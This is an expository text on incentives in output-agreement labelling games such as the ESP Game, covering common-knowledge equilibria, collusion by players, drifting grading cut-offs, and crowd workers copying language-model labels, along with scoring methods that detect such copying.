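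The ESP Game's tags came from a different group of people, who were playing for fun on a public website, so the blocker may not account for the whole difference. Tags can also be more varied without being more specific, as with "car", "vehicle" and "automobile". Goh's team pointed out that nobody had yet followed up the study to confirm that competition improves the tags.

Steinmayr expected KissKissBan to frustrate players less than a hidden list with a zero score. Losing five seconds is a milder penalty than losing the round, and players may accept being outguessed by a person more easily than being penalized for a word on a list. That would be an important advantage because the game depends on people coming back.

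KissKissBan also needs more of the players' time. At 3.89 tags per minute, a pair in the ESP Game took about 15 seconds per tag, or 31 seconds of human time. If a couple in KissKissBan matched just as quickly, the round would last 22 seconds including the blocker's turn, or 67 seconds of human time for the three players. Each person would produce about 53 tags per hour, compared with 117 in the ESP Game, and fewer still if blocked words slowed the couple down.

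## When one player knows more than the other

A birdwatcher playing the ESP Game sees a picture of a woodcock. The partner is a stranger who probably sees only a brown bird with a long beak, so the birdwatcher types "bird". Waggoner and Chen use this example to introduce a problem that higher points for rare words can't solve, because "woodcock" earns nothing if the partner can't recognise one.

In Jain and Parkes's model, a player misses "Ferrari" only by chance and might think of it next time. Waggoner and Chen instead model what each player can tell apart, and work out how much of that knowledge a reward for matching can get players to reveal.

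### What both players can tell apart

The model has a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. For an image, a state could be a complete description: it shows a dog that is running, the dog is not a dachshund, there is grass in the background, and so on. Each player has a partition, which sorts the states into groups. The player learns which group contains the true state, but can't tell the states within that group apart. This group is the player's signal. Both players start with the same probabilities for the states, and each knows the other's partition but not which group the other has observed.

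Suppose the image shows a woodcock, a snipe (a similar bird), a hare or a rabbit. The birdwatcher can tell the two birds apart but not the hare from the rabbit. The partner, who keeps rabbits, has the opposite problem:

| | Groups the player can tell apart |
|---|---|
| Birdwatcher | woodcock / snipe / hare or rabbit |
| Rabbit keeper | woodcock or snipe / hare / rabbit |
| Common knowledge | woodcock or snipe / hare or rabbit |

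The last row is the finest partition that is at least as coarse as both players' partitions. We find it by grouping any two states that either player can't tell apart, then merging overlapping groups until none overlap. This partition shows what is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely. Here the only common knowledge is whether the animal is a bird, although each player knows more than that about half of the animals.

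Waggoner and Chen also describe answers that are true but vague. In their example, a person who knows that today is 2 August can truthfully say "August" or "summer", but "August" is more specific. Someone who answers by season has to say "summer" on every summer day, and can't switch to "August" on 3 August. An honest report uses everything a player knows, while an answer from common knowledge uses only what both players are sure to share.

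### Answering from common knowledge

Their first theorem is that output agreement has a strict equilibrium in which both players answer from common knowledge. It holds for any question that has one correct answer for a given set of beliefs, as long as the reward falls whenever the two answers move further apart.

To prove this, suppose both players use only what is common knowledge. They then work from the same information and reach the same answer in every state, so they always match and earn the maximum. A player who gives any other answer earns less. The birdwatcher and the rabbit keeper would both type "bird" for a woodcock and for a snipe.

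The ESP Game fits this less well, because players type lists of words and there are many good lists. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, an earlier version of the paper, Waggoner and Chen (2013) describe an equilibrium in which each player lists only words that are relevant according to common knowledge. A player could switch to another list and lose nothing if the new list still contained a matching word. Only a list with no relevant words would be worse.

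So the birdwatcher can type "woodcock" and then "bird", losing only a second or two, but the round then ends on "bird". The ESP Game's server also stored the unmatched guesses, and von Ahn and Dabbish noted that someone could use them. They ignored these guesses in their own tests to keep quality high, since a word from a single player may be either expert knowledge or a mistake.

### Why no reward can guarantee more

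A different reward may not get players to tag a woodcock more specifically than "bird." Waggoner and Chen's second theorem is that no reward based only on the players' answers can guarantee a strict equilibrium more specific than common knowledge, unless the designer assumes something about what the players know.

A birdwatcher who can tell a woodcock from a snipe may be paired with someone who can't. The partner sees no difference between the two birds, so they answer the same way for both, whether by always typing "bird" or by guessing at random. The birdwatcher's expected reward for typing "woodcock" is therefore the same for either bird, and so is the expected reward for typing "snipe". If "woodcock" is the best answer for a woodcock, it is also the best answer for a snipe, so no reward based on the players' answers can make each name the single best answer for its own bird.

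A designer could pay both players a fixed amount whatever they typed. The birdwatcher would then earn the same whether or not the labels were honest, which is why the theorem concerns strict equilibria.

The theorem doesn't rule out honest answers from particular groups of players. In the earlier example with equal numbers of wolves and dogs, the animal was never common knowledge, because either player could make a mistake. Honest reporting was still a strict equilibrium, since each player could expect the partner to have seen the same animal. That assumption about the players' information fails for the birdwatcher and the partner who can't tell the birds apart.

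Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, assume instead that people who know more can also predict what people who know less will say. In their example, most people asked which US state is closest to Africa guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this can predict that most people will say Florida, and may give that answer too if the reward depends on matching. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore design payment schemes in which people give both their own answer and the answers they would expect from less informed people, and the better-informed kind of answer earns more.

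In an image game, the birdwatcher would enter "woodcock" and add that most people would say "bird", so the designer would no longer have to choose between the two. But other players would also have to be able to recognise a woodcock. Otherwise nobody else's answers would depend on which bird it was, and the argument behind the second theorem would apply again. Some of the schemes also require the designer to know in advance which kinds of information are better, though one scheme estimates this from a large number of tasks.

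In *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021), people give an answer and predict what others will answer. The predictions are then used to rank the answers, and the ranking is meant to place those of more sophisticated people higher, even if those people are in the minority. This could help a designer pick out "Maine", but only if the people who know that answer are willing to give it.

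### When both know the answer and type another

An equilibrium based on common knowledge always exists, but players still have to find it. Suppose they start with honest answers. Each player works out what to type if the partner is honest, then what the partner would type in reply, and so on. Waggoner and Chen use a three-state example to show that this reasoning can lead to the wrong answer.

The three states have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The correct answer is "star" in the first and "triangle" in the other two. The states could be three drawings, the second of which is a triangle that some people mistake for a star. Player 1 can distinguish only the first state from the other two, and Player 2 only the third. Each has to give the most likely answer, and they earn 1 if their answers match and 0 if they don't.

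| | First state (0.40) | Second state (0.35) | Third state (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | star | triangle | triangle |
| Honest player 1 | star | triangle | triangle |
| Honest player 2 | star | star | triangle |
| Player 1's best reply to an honest player 2 | star | star | star |
| Player 2's best reply to that | star | star | star |

Player 1 always knows the correct answer. In the first two states, player 2 has to guess, and "star" is correct with probability 0.40/0.75, or 53%. An honest player 2 therefore says "star" in both states.

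Now suppose player 1 knows that the answer is "triangle" but not whether the state is the second or the third. The probability that it is the second is 58% (0.35/0.60), and in that state player 2 says "star". Player 1 is therefore more likely to match by saying "star", despite knowing that it is wrong. Since player 1 now says "star" in every state, player 2 should say it too, even in the third state, where both players know the answer is "triangle".

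Starting from an honest player 1 makes no difference. Player 2's best reply is then to be honest, and the rest follows as before.

The players earn more at each step. Two honest players match 65% of the time, an honest player 2 and a player 1 who always says "star" match 75% of the time, and two players who always say "star" match every time. But the designer ends up with less accurate labels. Every match between the honest players is correct, whereas 60% of the matches are wrong when both players always say "star".

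The players could also have matched every time by always saying "triangle", which would have been right 60% of the time. The first theorem guarantees this equilibrium. Player 1 can't tell the second state from the third, and player 2 can't tell the first from the second, so all three states are in one group of the common-knowledge partition. Without information about the state, "triangle" is the most likely answer.

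"Triangle" isn't common knowledge in the third state, even though both players know it. Player 1 thinks the state might be the second, in which player 2 would be unsure. So player 1 doesn't know that player 2 knows, which is enough to make "triangle" a risky answer.

Waggoner and Chen describe how to make the example as bad as one likes. For example, there might be ten drawings, of which only the first is a star, with probabilities falling evenly from 10.9% for the first to 9.1% for the tenth. Player 2 can't tell the first from the second, the third from the fourth, and so on up to the tenth. Player 1 recognises the first and the tenth but can't tell the second from the third, the fourth from the fifth, and so on.

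An honest player 2 says "star" for the first two drawings. Player 1 can't tell the second drawing from the third but thinks the second is slightly more likely, so player 1 says "star" for both. Player 2 then has a reason to say "star" for the third and fourth. After nine replies, both players say "star" for every drawing, although the answer is "triangle" 89% of the time.

Each step in this longer example depends on a tiny advantage. A player who sees the second or third drawing has a 50.5% chance of matching with "star" and a 49.5% chance with "triangle". Few people would notice that difference or follow the argument through nine replies. In the three-state example, the advantage is 58% to 42% and two replies are enough. In the 2013 version, Waggoner and Chen don't claim that people play this way. ESP Game players also know far less about each other than the model assumes, and they can type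 "triangle" after "star" fails.

Still, choosing a different reward wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Waggoner and Chen prove that when there are three or more states and the question asks for the most likely value or the median, no output-agreement reward ensures that such reasoning ends at the common-knowledge answer.

### Answers that can be averaged

The reasoning does work when players report a mean, such as the expected number of cells in a microscope image. In Waggoner and Chen's game, players lose points in proportion to the square of the distance between their answers. A player's best reply is then the average of the partner's possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

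The same three states show the difference. Let "star" count as 0 and "triangle" as 1, and ask for the expected value. Starting from an honest player 1, the reports are:

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest player 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2's best reply | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Player 1's best reply | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Player 2's best reply | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
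| Player 1's best reply | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Where the replies end up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For example, player 2 can't tell the first two states apart, and player 1 reports 0 in one and 1 in the other. The weighted average of those reports is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47.

Averaging brings the reports closer together but keeps their overall mean at 0.60 in every row, so they can settle only at that value, which is the correct expected value for someone who has only common knowledge. When players instead have to choose between "star" and "triangle", a probability of 53% and one of 99% produce the same answer, so the overall share of "star" can change at every step. Here it rises from 40% to 100%.

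The final reports are correct on average, but they are the same in every state, so the designer learns nothing about the particular image. The method also doesn't carry over to tags, because a player has to choose either "woodcock" or "bird" and can't average the two.

### A rare animal

Common answers can also replace rare ones when both players are equally good at recognising the image. In a variation of the earlier wolf example, only 10% of the images show wolves and the rest show dogs. Each player still sees the animal correctly 80% of the time.

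A player sees a wolf on 26% of the images: 8% are wolves seen correctly (0.1 × 0.8) and 18% are dogs mistaken for wolves (0.9 × 0.2). After seeing a wolf, the player should therefore put the chance that it really is one at 0.08/0.26, or 31%. The chance that an honest partner also saw a wolf is

0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.385.

A player who sees a wolf earns 0.385 on average by typing "wolf" and 0.615 by typing "dog". A player who sees a dog also does better by typing "dog", which earns 0.78. Honest reporting is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and both players do best by typing "dog" for every image.

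These players are arguably being honest. Someone who sees a wolf but knows how rare wolves are should conclude that the animal is probably a dog, and in this example the word more likely to match is always the one the player thinks is more likely to be correct. But the designer loses information by collecting only the players' conclusions. If two players independently see a wolf, the chance that it is a wolf rises to 64%, and if three do, it rises to 88%. No single player has enough evidence to type "wolf", so the game never combines the sightings.

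When a game rewards every match equally, players benefit from reporting honestly only if their accuracy is higher than the share of images that show the more common animal. If 10% of the images show wolves, players need to be right more than 90% of the time, and if 1% do, more than 99%. Subtracting the amount of agreement expected by chance can restore the incentive to report honestly.

Replacing one of the players with a zoologist who never makes a mistake doesn't help. When an animal looks like a wolf to the other player, there is still only a 31% chance that it is one and that an honest zoologist will type "wolf". The other player therefore always types "dog". The zoologist expects this and types "dog" too, even when the animal is a wolf.

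This example also shows how little the first theorem may guarantee. Waggoner and Chen illustrate common knowledge with two players who can always tell dogs from other things. If one player sometimes makes mistakes, as in this example, no image makes it common knowledge that the animal is a wolf. In the equilibrium based on common knowledge, the players then type "dog" every time without looking at the image.

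### Film experts in a tagging game

In *Time-based tags for fiction movies*, Melgar Estrada, Hildebrand and colleagues tested whether experts use their knowledge in a tagging game. They recruited 18 film experts, including archivists, historians and filmmakers, and 18 people with no special interest in film. Both groups played Waisda?, a game from the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, to tag five short clips, including scenes from Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* and Carl Theodor Dreyer's *Vampyr*. Players type tags while a video runs and score more for tags that match other players' tags.

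The experts entered 79 tags each on average and the novices 85, but the difference was not clear. Both groups mostly named what they could see, such as a door, a train or a shadow. One expert said these tags would help someone looking for footage of a train, but not someone looking for a silent expressionist horror film.

The experts' knowledge did appear among the rarer tags. They used 20 terms for framing and camera movement, including "deep focus", "crane shot" and "low angle". The novices used only one, "close-up". But 15 of the experts' 20 terms appeared only once in the whole experiment, so they couldn't have matched anything another expert typed. Some experts also had different names for the same technique, so two of them may both recognise it and still fail to match. When the camera turned to follow the action, they wrote "camera pan", "pan shot" or "panning".

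Melgar Estrada and colleagues conclude that competitive games are a poor way to collect expert descriptions. Their experiment gives only limited evidence that the reward is to blame, because they didn't compare the game with experts tagging at their own pace. Players in all groups complained about time pressure, and one expert said this was no professional way of working. The researchers had also changed the scoring, so that players who believed they were matching other people scored by matching a list the researchers had written, which included technical terms. And the experiment compared experts with novices without pairing them, so it doesn't show how an expert would adapt to a partner they knew was a novice.

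The researchers suggest dividing the work, with experts supplying only the technical terms and novices describing what is visible. Half the players received instructions listing technical terms among the kinds of tags they could enter. Among these players, technical terms made up 7.8% of the experts' tags and 3.5% of the novices'. But the instructions made no clear difference to how often experts used technical terms, so experts might need to be asked for those terms alone.

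### Rooms for specialists

Another way to get "woodcock" is to pair birdwatchers with each other. Von Ahn and Dabbish proposed "theme rooms", where people would play with one kind of image. Students at a university might label a photograph of one of its lecturers with the lecturer's name, where the average player might type "man". Players in an art room might tag a painting with its title, the painter and perhaps the year. The images for a room could come from web directories or be selected using tags from the ordinary game. Only the general version was running in 2003, so they hadn't tested the idea.

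Waggoner and Chen's model explains why it could work. Common knowledge depends on who is playing, and for two birdwatchers it can include the difference between a woodcock and a snipe. In the 2013 version, Waggoner and Chen write more generally that a group of experts could give very good answers to questions whose answers are common knowledge in their field.

The players would also need to know they had been paired with a specialist. If anyone can enter the bird room, a birdwatcher who types one word should choose "woodcock" only if more than half of the likely partners would type it too. In Sontuoso and Bhatia's experiment, people favoured words common in their own country more often when they knew their partner lived there, which suggests that players would respond to such information. ARTigo shows only artworks but is open to everybody, and its tags still tend to be too superficial for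 art historians.

Even two birdwatchers who know of each other's expertise could settle on "bird", because that label is also common knowledge between them and matches just as well as "woodcock". A theme room that asked for the species, or banned "bird" from the start, would give them a reason to type "woodcock".

Specialists will find it harder to agree on matters of judgement. In *The Ordinal Annotation Game*, Pinitas (2026) compared two studies in which people turned a mouse wheel to record changes as they happened. In the first, 20 people tracked the intensity of a colour and the pitch of a sound. In the second, five researchers watched clips from shooting games and recorded how engaging the play seemed. Pinitas converted each recording into a series of "up", "down" and "no change", then measured how often each person's entry changed and how often it matched the most common entry.

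The more often people's entries changed, the more they agreed with the majority on colour and pitch (slopes of 0.63 and 0.57), but the less they agreed on engagement (about −0.98). Pinitas attributes this to attentive people noticing the same changes in a colour but judging engagement by their own criteria. If so, paying closer attention would help a player match on "red" but not on "exciting".

The evidence for this is weak. The second study had only five participants, and the two studies used different material and mostly different people. Nobody earned anything for agreeing or saw what the others had entered, so these weren't output-agreement games. Both measures also come from the same entries. If most people record "no change" most of the time, anyone who records more changes will disagree with the majority more often, whatever the reason. Pinitas argues that the colour and pitch results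 rule this out, since the same calculation gave positive slopes there. But in those tasks the colour and pitch really were changing, so a person who recorded few changes would have missed changes that the majority noticed.

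## How players can agree without looking at the image

Two birdwatchers who type "bird" for a woodcock hold back part of what they know. Players who type the same word for every image reveal nothing about the images, yet they can earn more than honest players. In the earlier example of wolves and dogs, they earned 1 per image, while honest players earned 0.68.

### Why a different reward doesn't remove the option

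Waggoner and Chen call a strategy uninformative if the player's answers follow the same probabilities whatever the player sees. Typing "dog" every time is uninformative, and so is tossing a coin between "dog" and "wolf". Their third theorem covers every scheme that rewards people based only on their answers. Without the images, such a scheme is a simple game defined by a table of rewards. The scheme has an uninformative equilibrium if and only if this game has an equilibrium.

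If a partner's answers don't depend on the image, looking at the image doesn't help a player predict them. An answer that is best for one image is therefore best for every image, and only the table of rewards determines whether both players are giving their best answers.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and possible answers has at least one equilibrium, if players may choose at random. The ESP Game accepts words of up to 13 characters, so its possible answers are finite. Any scoring rule based on those answers would therefore have an uninformative equilibrium, in which players ignore the image. For instance, if players scored points for typing different words, one could always type "wolf" and the other always "dog". A game with unlimited answers can avoid this, but not in a useful way. If the player who names the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium,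 because somebody can always name a larger one.

The theorem doesn't determine how high players score in an uninformative equilibrium. Two players who each choose between "wolf" and "dog" by coin toss match half the time and score lower than honest players. A designer can therefore try to make players score lower in every such equilibrium than they would by being honest. Output agreement can't do this, because players who settle on one word get the maximum score. A designer can also check some answers, for example by mixing in images with known tags. The theorem then doesn't apply, because the reward depends on the image as well as on what people type.

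### A plan to type "a"

Players still have to settle on the same word without talking to each other, so Von Ahn and Dabbish worried about arrangements made outside the game. Players might follow a public plan to type "a" for every image, friends might try to play together, or one person might play both sides.

Random pairing at fixed half-minute marks makes it hard for friends to meet when many people are waiting. With a hundred people waiting, two friends have about a 1% chance of being paired. The designers expected hundreds or thousands of people to play at once, but far fewer did in 2003. At 3.89 tags per minute, the 1,271,451 tags represent about 5,400 hours of play by pairs. The four months in which they were collected contain about 2,950 hours, so on average fewer than two pairs were playing at any moment. Since a game lasted two and a half minutes, an average of fewer than one player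 would have been waiting at each half-minute mark. Two friends who logged in together at a quiet time might well have been the only people waiting.

The server also does not pair two players who have the same IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This stops people from opening the game twice and playing both sides, though someone with two internet connections can still do this. It probably also separates friends in the same house or office, who often share an address.

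Random pairing counters the public plan by making it score worse than honest play unless enough players join. Suppose each player types one word. Honest players score 0.68 with each other, while a player who types "a" scores 1 with a fellow conspirator and 0 with anyone else. Typing "a" therefore scores better only if more than 40% of partners do it too. The threshold for always typing "dog" is lower, at 26%, because "dog" also matches an honest partner half the time, so a group that wanted to spoil the tags would do better to choose a common word than a meaningless one.

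If a plan to type "a" spread that far, the server could replace live partners with recordings. A player recorded before the plan existed won't type "a", and von Ahn and Dabbish expected people to give up once they noticed the trick had stopped working. Even if every live player had joined in, using recordings for 60% of the partners would be enough to make honest play the better strategy.

Players can also type "a" first and then play normally. Suppose this takes one extra second. An ordinary match takes about 15 seconds, so they make up the lost second if one partner in 15 does the same. To remove that advantage, recordings would have to replace more than nine partners in ten. This version does less damage because the players still produce proper tags with everyone else, but it is much harder to discourage.

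The designers also proposed watching the average time that pairs take to match, which would fall sharply if many people were typing "a". This would detect a large conspiracy. If half of all players joined, a quarter of the pairs would be two conspirators. Assuming that these pairs match in a second and get through all 15 images, the average time would fall by about a third. If a tenth of players joined, only one pair in a hundred would be two conspirators, and the average would fall by little more than 1%, which nobody would notice among the normal variation. About 1.5% of the new tags would still be "a".

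Von Ahn and Dabbish suggested another defence that works better against small-scale collusion. Once a pair has matched on a word, they can't use it again that session, so agreeing to type "a" works only on the first image. Conspirators could respond by typing "one" for the first image, "two" for the second and so on. A confirmation threshold counters this by requiring more than one pair to match on a word before it becomes a tag. "One" would then become a tag only if the same image came first for more than one pair of conspirators. When two such pairs each see 15 images in random order, an image they share has a one in 15 chance of appearing in the same position for both.

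This protection weakens as more conspirators see the image. If five cheating pairs see it, there is about an even chance that at least two see it in the same position. But if only one pair in a hundred is cheating, even two cheating pairs will rarely see the same image. The defence also hinders honest players. The session-long ban stops them from typing "dog" for two different dogs in the same game, and a threshold of two at least halves the rate at which they produce tags. The designers described this defence as an alternative, and the game they were running in 2003 had a threshold of one.

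### Agreement that decays without a plan

Players can also stop answering honestly without anyone planning it. Frongillo and colleagues show how this can happen when people's impressions vary by degree but they must answer "high" or "low". Their main example is essay grading, but deciding whether a photograph is "blurred" or "sharp" would raise the same problem.

In their model, each grader's impression of an essay is a number: the essay's quality, which is the same for every grader, plus the grader's own error. Quality and error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two graders each say "high" or "low" and earn 1 if they match. The designer announces a cut-off, and graders are supposed to say "high" for impressions above it.

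Suppose the cut-off is 0.1. If a grader's impression is above the cut-off, there is about a 64% chance that the partner's is too, and if it is below, there is a 69% chance that the partner's is also below. Both chances are over one half, which was the condition for honesty in the wolf example, so by the usual test the incentive seems fine.

These are averages over all graders on each side of the cut-off, but a grader just above it faces different odds. Suppose a grader's impression is 0.11. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of any impression is due to error, and the grader should expect the partner's impression to be around 0.055, which is below the cut-off. The chance that the partner says "high" is about 0.48, so the grader does better to say "low".

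The same reasoning applies to everyone between 0.1 and 0.2, since half of 0.2 is 0.1. Graders nearest the cut-off have the strongest reason to switch, so Frongillo and colleagues suppose that a few of them do, which in effect raises the cut-off, say to 0.13. Graders just above 0.13 then have a reason to say "low", so the cut-off moves to 0.16, and the process continues without end.

In this model, the best reply to any cut-off is a cut-off twice as high. If a tenth of the graders adopt the best reply in each round, the average cut-off rises by 10% each time:

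| Round | Cut-off | Graders who say "high" | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 47% | 67% |
| 12 | 0.31 | 41% | 68% |
| 24 | 0.98 | 24% | 74% |
| 36 | 3.09 | 1% | 98% |

The graders match more and more often while their answers become useless. If the designer had announced a cut-off slightly below 0, everybody would have ended up saying "high" instead. The chain of replies over ten drawings, in which two players ended up calling every drawing a star, worked similarly, except that those players did all the reasoning in their heads before answering. The graders can make each small change from experience.

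### When a cut-off holds

A cut-off can be an equilibrium only if a grader whose impression falls exactly on it thinks the partner's impression is equally likely to be above or below it. In the bell-curve example, this is true only at 0. At 0.1, the grader thinks there is a 51.6% chance that the partner's impression is below the cut-off.

Even with the cut-off at 0, the equilibrium is unstable. Frongillo and colleagues test stability by raising the cut-off and the grader's own impression together and checking whether the partner becomes more likely to fall below the cut-off. If so, a cut-off that slips upward leaves borderline graders expecting "low", so they say "low" and push it further up. If the partner becomes less likely to fall below it, borderline graders push the cut-off back, and the equilibrium is stable. With a single bell curve, the chance always increases, because the higher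 an impression is, the more likely it is that another person's will be lower. The proof assumes that, for any fixed cut-off, a higher impression always makes it more likely that the partner is above it.

This can change when impressions fall into two separate clusters. If a grader's impression is slightly above the midpoint between the clusters, it probably comes from the upper one. The partner's impression probably does too, and is likely to be higher. In Frongillo and colleagues' calculations, the midpoint becomes a stable cut-off once the graders' errors are small enough. With three clusters, there are two stable cut-offs, one in each gap. Saying "low" every time remains stable, but small mistakes no longer lead graders to do so.

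This suggests some tags are safer than others. Few photographs show something halfway between a wolf and a car, so players' impressions fall into two distinct clusters. Photographs can be "old", "pretty" or "crowded" to any degree, so the drift is a greater danger with those tags. Frongillo and colleagues don't expect their single scale to fit a choice among "cat", "dog" and "fish", which would need more than one dimension.

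The drift also takes time. In the model, the designer publishes a norm, and the same people answer many rounds of similar questions. They learn how others have been answering, and in each round a small share of them switch to the best reply. ESP Game players also come back for many games, but nobody publishes a cut-off for "crowded", and players can try both words on the same image.

Graders would also need to notice that switching gets them more matches, and near the middle the gain is tiny. Someone who moves from a cut-off of 0.1 to the best reply of 0.2 changes their answer on about 3% of essays and gains roughly one extra match in 2,200. It's hard to believe anyone would learn this from experience. Moving from a cut-off of 1 to the best reply gains about one match in 35. A cut-off near the middle may therefore last a long time in practice, while a strict one, such as a teacher's high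 standard for a good mark, could collapse fairly quickly.

Careful graders slow the drift further. If error accounted for only a tenth of the variation in impressions, the best reply to a cut-off of 0.1 would be 0.111 instead of 0.2. Frongillo and colleagues suggest that people who make little effort are the most likely to shift the cut-off, since their impressions give them less reason to keep to it.

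### Copying whatever scores best

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, had already studied a simpler kind of learning. In their model, players don't adjust a cut-off. Each one follows a fixed strategy, such as honesty or "always dog", and players gradually move to strategies that score better. Replicator dynamics, which biologists first used to study evolution, describes the change with a formula:

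growth of a strategy's share = its share × (its average score − the average score of all players).

Strategies that score above average spread as players abandon those that score below average. In the wolf example, suppose 30% of players always type "dog" and the rest are honest. Those who always type "dog" average 0.65 per image, and honest players average 0.626. The difference is small, but it leads more players to type "dog", which raises the score for typing it. Once half the players always type "dog", they average 0.75 and honest players only 0.59.

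Shnayder and colleagues found the same pattern in an example with two equally common kinds of task, where people recognise the first kind correctly 80% of the time and the second 90%. Populations that started out at least half honest could end up giving one answer to everything. Their figures imply that honesty dies out if more than 35% of players always give the first answer and the rest are honest, or if more than 31% always give the second and the rest are honest.

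Below those shares, though, the few players who ignore the task die out. Honesty is stable in this model, whereas even the best cut-off was unstable in the bell-curve model. The results differ because players in the simpler model have no borderline cases. They have seen one thing or the other, so they can't change their answers gradually.

The researchers then used 325,523 assessments that students gave each other's work in 17 online courses. For each of 104 questions, they estimated how common each quality of work was and how students graded it. They simulated populations whose strategies included grading honestly, always giving the same grade, grading everything one step too high or too low, and merging neighbouring grades. They started the populations from 100 random mixtures of these strategies and counted how often everybody became honest. This happened much less often under output agreement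 than under rewards corrected for chance agreement.

The random starting points put honesty at a disadvantage. Most questions had three possible grades, for which the model has eight strategies, so on average only an eighth of the players started out honest. A real group would probably start with a much larger share of honest players. The estimates also treat the students' grades as their real opinions of the work, although Shnayder and colleagues say that students can and do give feedback without much thought.

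Withholding the reward when everyone agrees doesn't solve the problem either. In 2009, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings designed a reward that compares each player's answer with those of three others. A player who answers "yes" earns the main reward if exactly two of the others also say "yes", and nothing if all three do. A player whose answer differs from all three others earns a small amount. "Always yes" is then no longer an equilibrium, but Shnayder and colleagues found that populations settled very close to it.

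Suppose the main rewards are 1 and the reward for disagreeing with a unanimous group is 0.1. If 97% of players always say "yes" and 3% always say "no", both answers earn about the same, so nobody gains by switching. Waggoner and Chen's theorem predicts this kind of random mixture. Players no longer all give the same answer, but the designer still learns almost nothing about the tasks.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Shnayder and colleagues describe one in which workers on Mechanical Turk coordinated on an uninformative equilibrium under some rewards. In another, simple rewards encouraged effort, and workers didn't seem to coordinate in this way. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that coordinating was harder in the second experiment because it had so many possible answers. If so, it should also be harder in the ESP Game, with its large vocabulary, than on a question with two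 answers.

### Cues that take less effort than looking

A constant answer is easy to spot in the data, since every image gets the same tag. Players can avoid detection by agreeing to tag a trivial feature of the image, such as the colour of the top left corner. These tags vary from image to image, so banning "a" doesn't help, and pairs who see the same image at different times confirm each other's tag. The tags may describe the corner accurately, but they don't describe what the picture shows.

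Graders could agree by basing their answers on the first word of an essay, to use an example from Frongillo and colleagues. They think even more elaborate rewards can't completely rule this out, because the answers do depend on the task. People may also rely on an essay's category or stated difficulty without meaning to cheat. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes included coordination on such low-information signals in simulations with three million assessments from online courses.

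The ESP Game shows players one cue they can use to agree without looking at the image, the list of off-limits words. A program that played the Google Image Labeler without the images matched most of its partners using only that list.

Language models give labellers a much better shared cue. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a study in which up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise texts. The paper distinguishes a worker's carefully considered answer from a "cheap signal", such as a model's answer. Cheap signals can agree with each other more than careful answers do, especially if they come from the same model or models trained on similar data.

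Language models also tend to give the same answer when asked the same question again. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), researchers had a language model label the topics and opinions in texts several times, using a setting meant to vary its answers. The labels still agreed very closely, and the researchers warn that high agreement need not mean high quality. Two workers who don't know of each other will therefore usually get the same answer if they ask the same model.

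The one-word wolf game shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose honest players are right 80% of the time, and everyone who copies the model gets the same answer from it. The last column shows how many partners must use the same shortcut before it pays better than honesty:

| Shortcut | Matches an honest partner | Share of partners needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always "a" | 0% | 40% |
| Always "dog" | 50% | 26% |
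| Copy a model that is right 60% of the time | 56% | 21% |
| Copy a model that is right 70% of the time | 62% | 14% |
| Copy a model that is right 80% of the time | 68% | any |

A plan to type "a" works only if many players follow it. Copying the labels of a model that is as good as the players doesn't lower a player's expected score even if nobody else does it, and raises it as soon as one other player does. It also saves time, which isn't counted in the table. The safeguards of 2003 don't help much, because random pairing doesn't separate people who use the same model, and a second pair of copiers will confirm the first pair's mistakes.

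Honest pairs who match are right 94% of the time in this example. If both players copy a model that is right 70% of the time, they always match but are right only 70% of the time, because the second answer adds no information. A model that is better than the players would improve the tags, but the designer could then use it directly. Zhang and colleagues focus on tasks where the requester wants people's own judgement, such as which of two replies they prefer or whether a comment is offensive.

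Some researchers try to make copying harder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) disabled copying and pasting when it asked 165 people in the United States to label texts, and added checks for bots. This makes it harder to paste in a long text, but a one-word tag takes only a second to type. In the study, language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A worker whose partner was one of those coders would probably have scored better by copying a model.

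Zhang and colleagues instead have the requester ask a model the same questions and use its answers in the scoring. The score is how often two players match on the same question, minus how often their answers match across different questions to which the model gave the same answer. On the images that a model with 70% accuracy calls "dog", two players who copy the model always say "dog". They match 100% of the time both on the same image and across different images, so they score zero. Two honest players match 68% of the time on the same image and about 53% across different ones, so they score 0.15. A copier paired with an honest player also scores zero.

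This works only if the requester's model accounts for most of what the copiers have in common. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five language models and two sets of human judgements. When the requester and the workers used the same model and the score allowed for the requester's copy, people still agreed with each other more than the models' answers did. But some agreement between the models' answers usually remained. The method can therefore detect workers who copy some or all of their answers outright. Workers who first form their own opinion and then decide when to replace it with the model's are harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues think detecting them may require checking many answers against known ones.

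## Paying labellers for agreement beyond chance

People played the ESP Game for fun, and looking at the images was part of the fun. Someone who labels images for money may prefer to look at them as little as possible. Whoever pays them has to make it worthwhile both to look at the image and to report honestly what it shows.

### When looking is worth the trouble

In the game with equal numbers of wolves and dogs, a worker who looks matches an honest partner 68% of the time, and one who types "dog" without looking matches 50% of the time. Looking therefore raises the chance of a match by 0.18. A worker who cares only about money will look if

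gain in the chance of a match × payment for a match > cost of looking.

If looking takes time and attention that the worker values at one cent, a match has to pay more than 1/0.18 = 5.6 cents.

This assumes that every partner looks. If one partner in ten types "dog" without looking, the gain falls to 0.11 and a match has to pay 8.9 cents. Once more than 26% of partners do so, looking lowers the chance of a match, so a larger payment only gives workers a stronger reason to type "dog" without looking.

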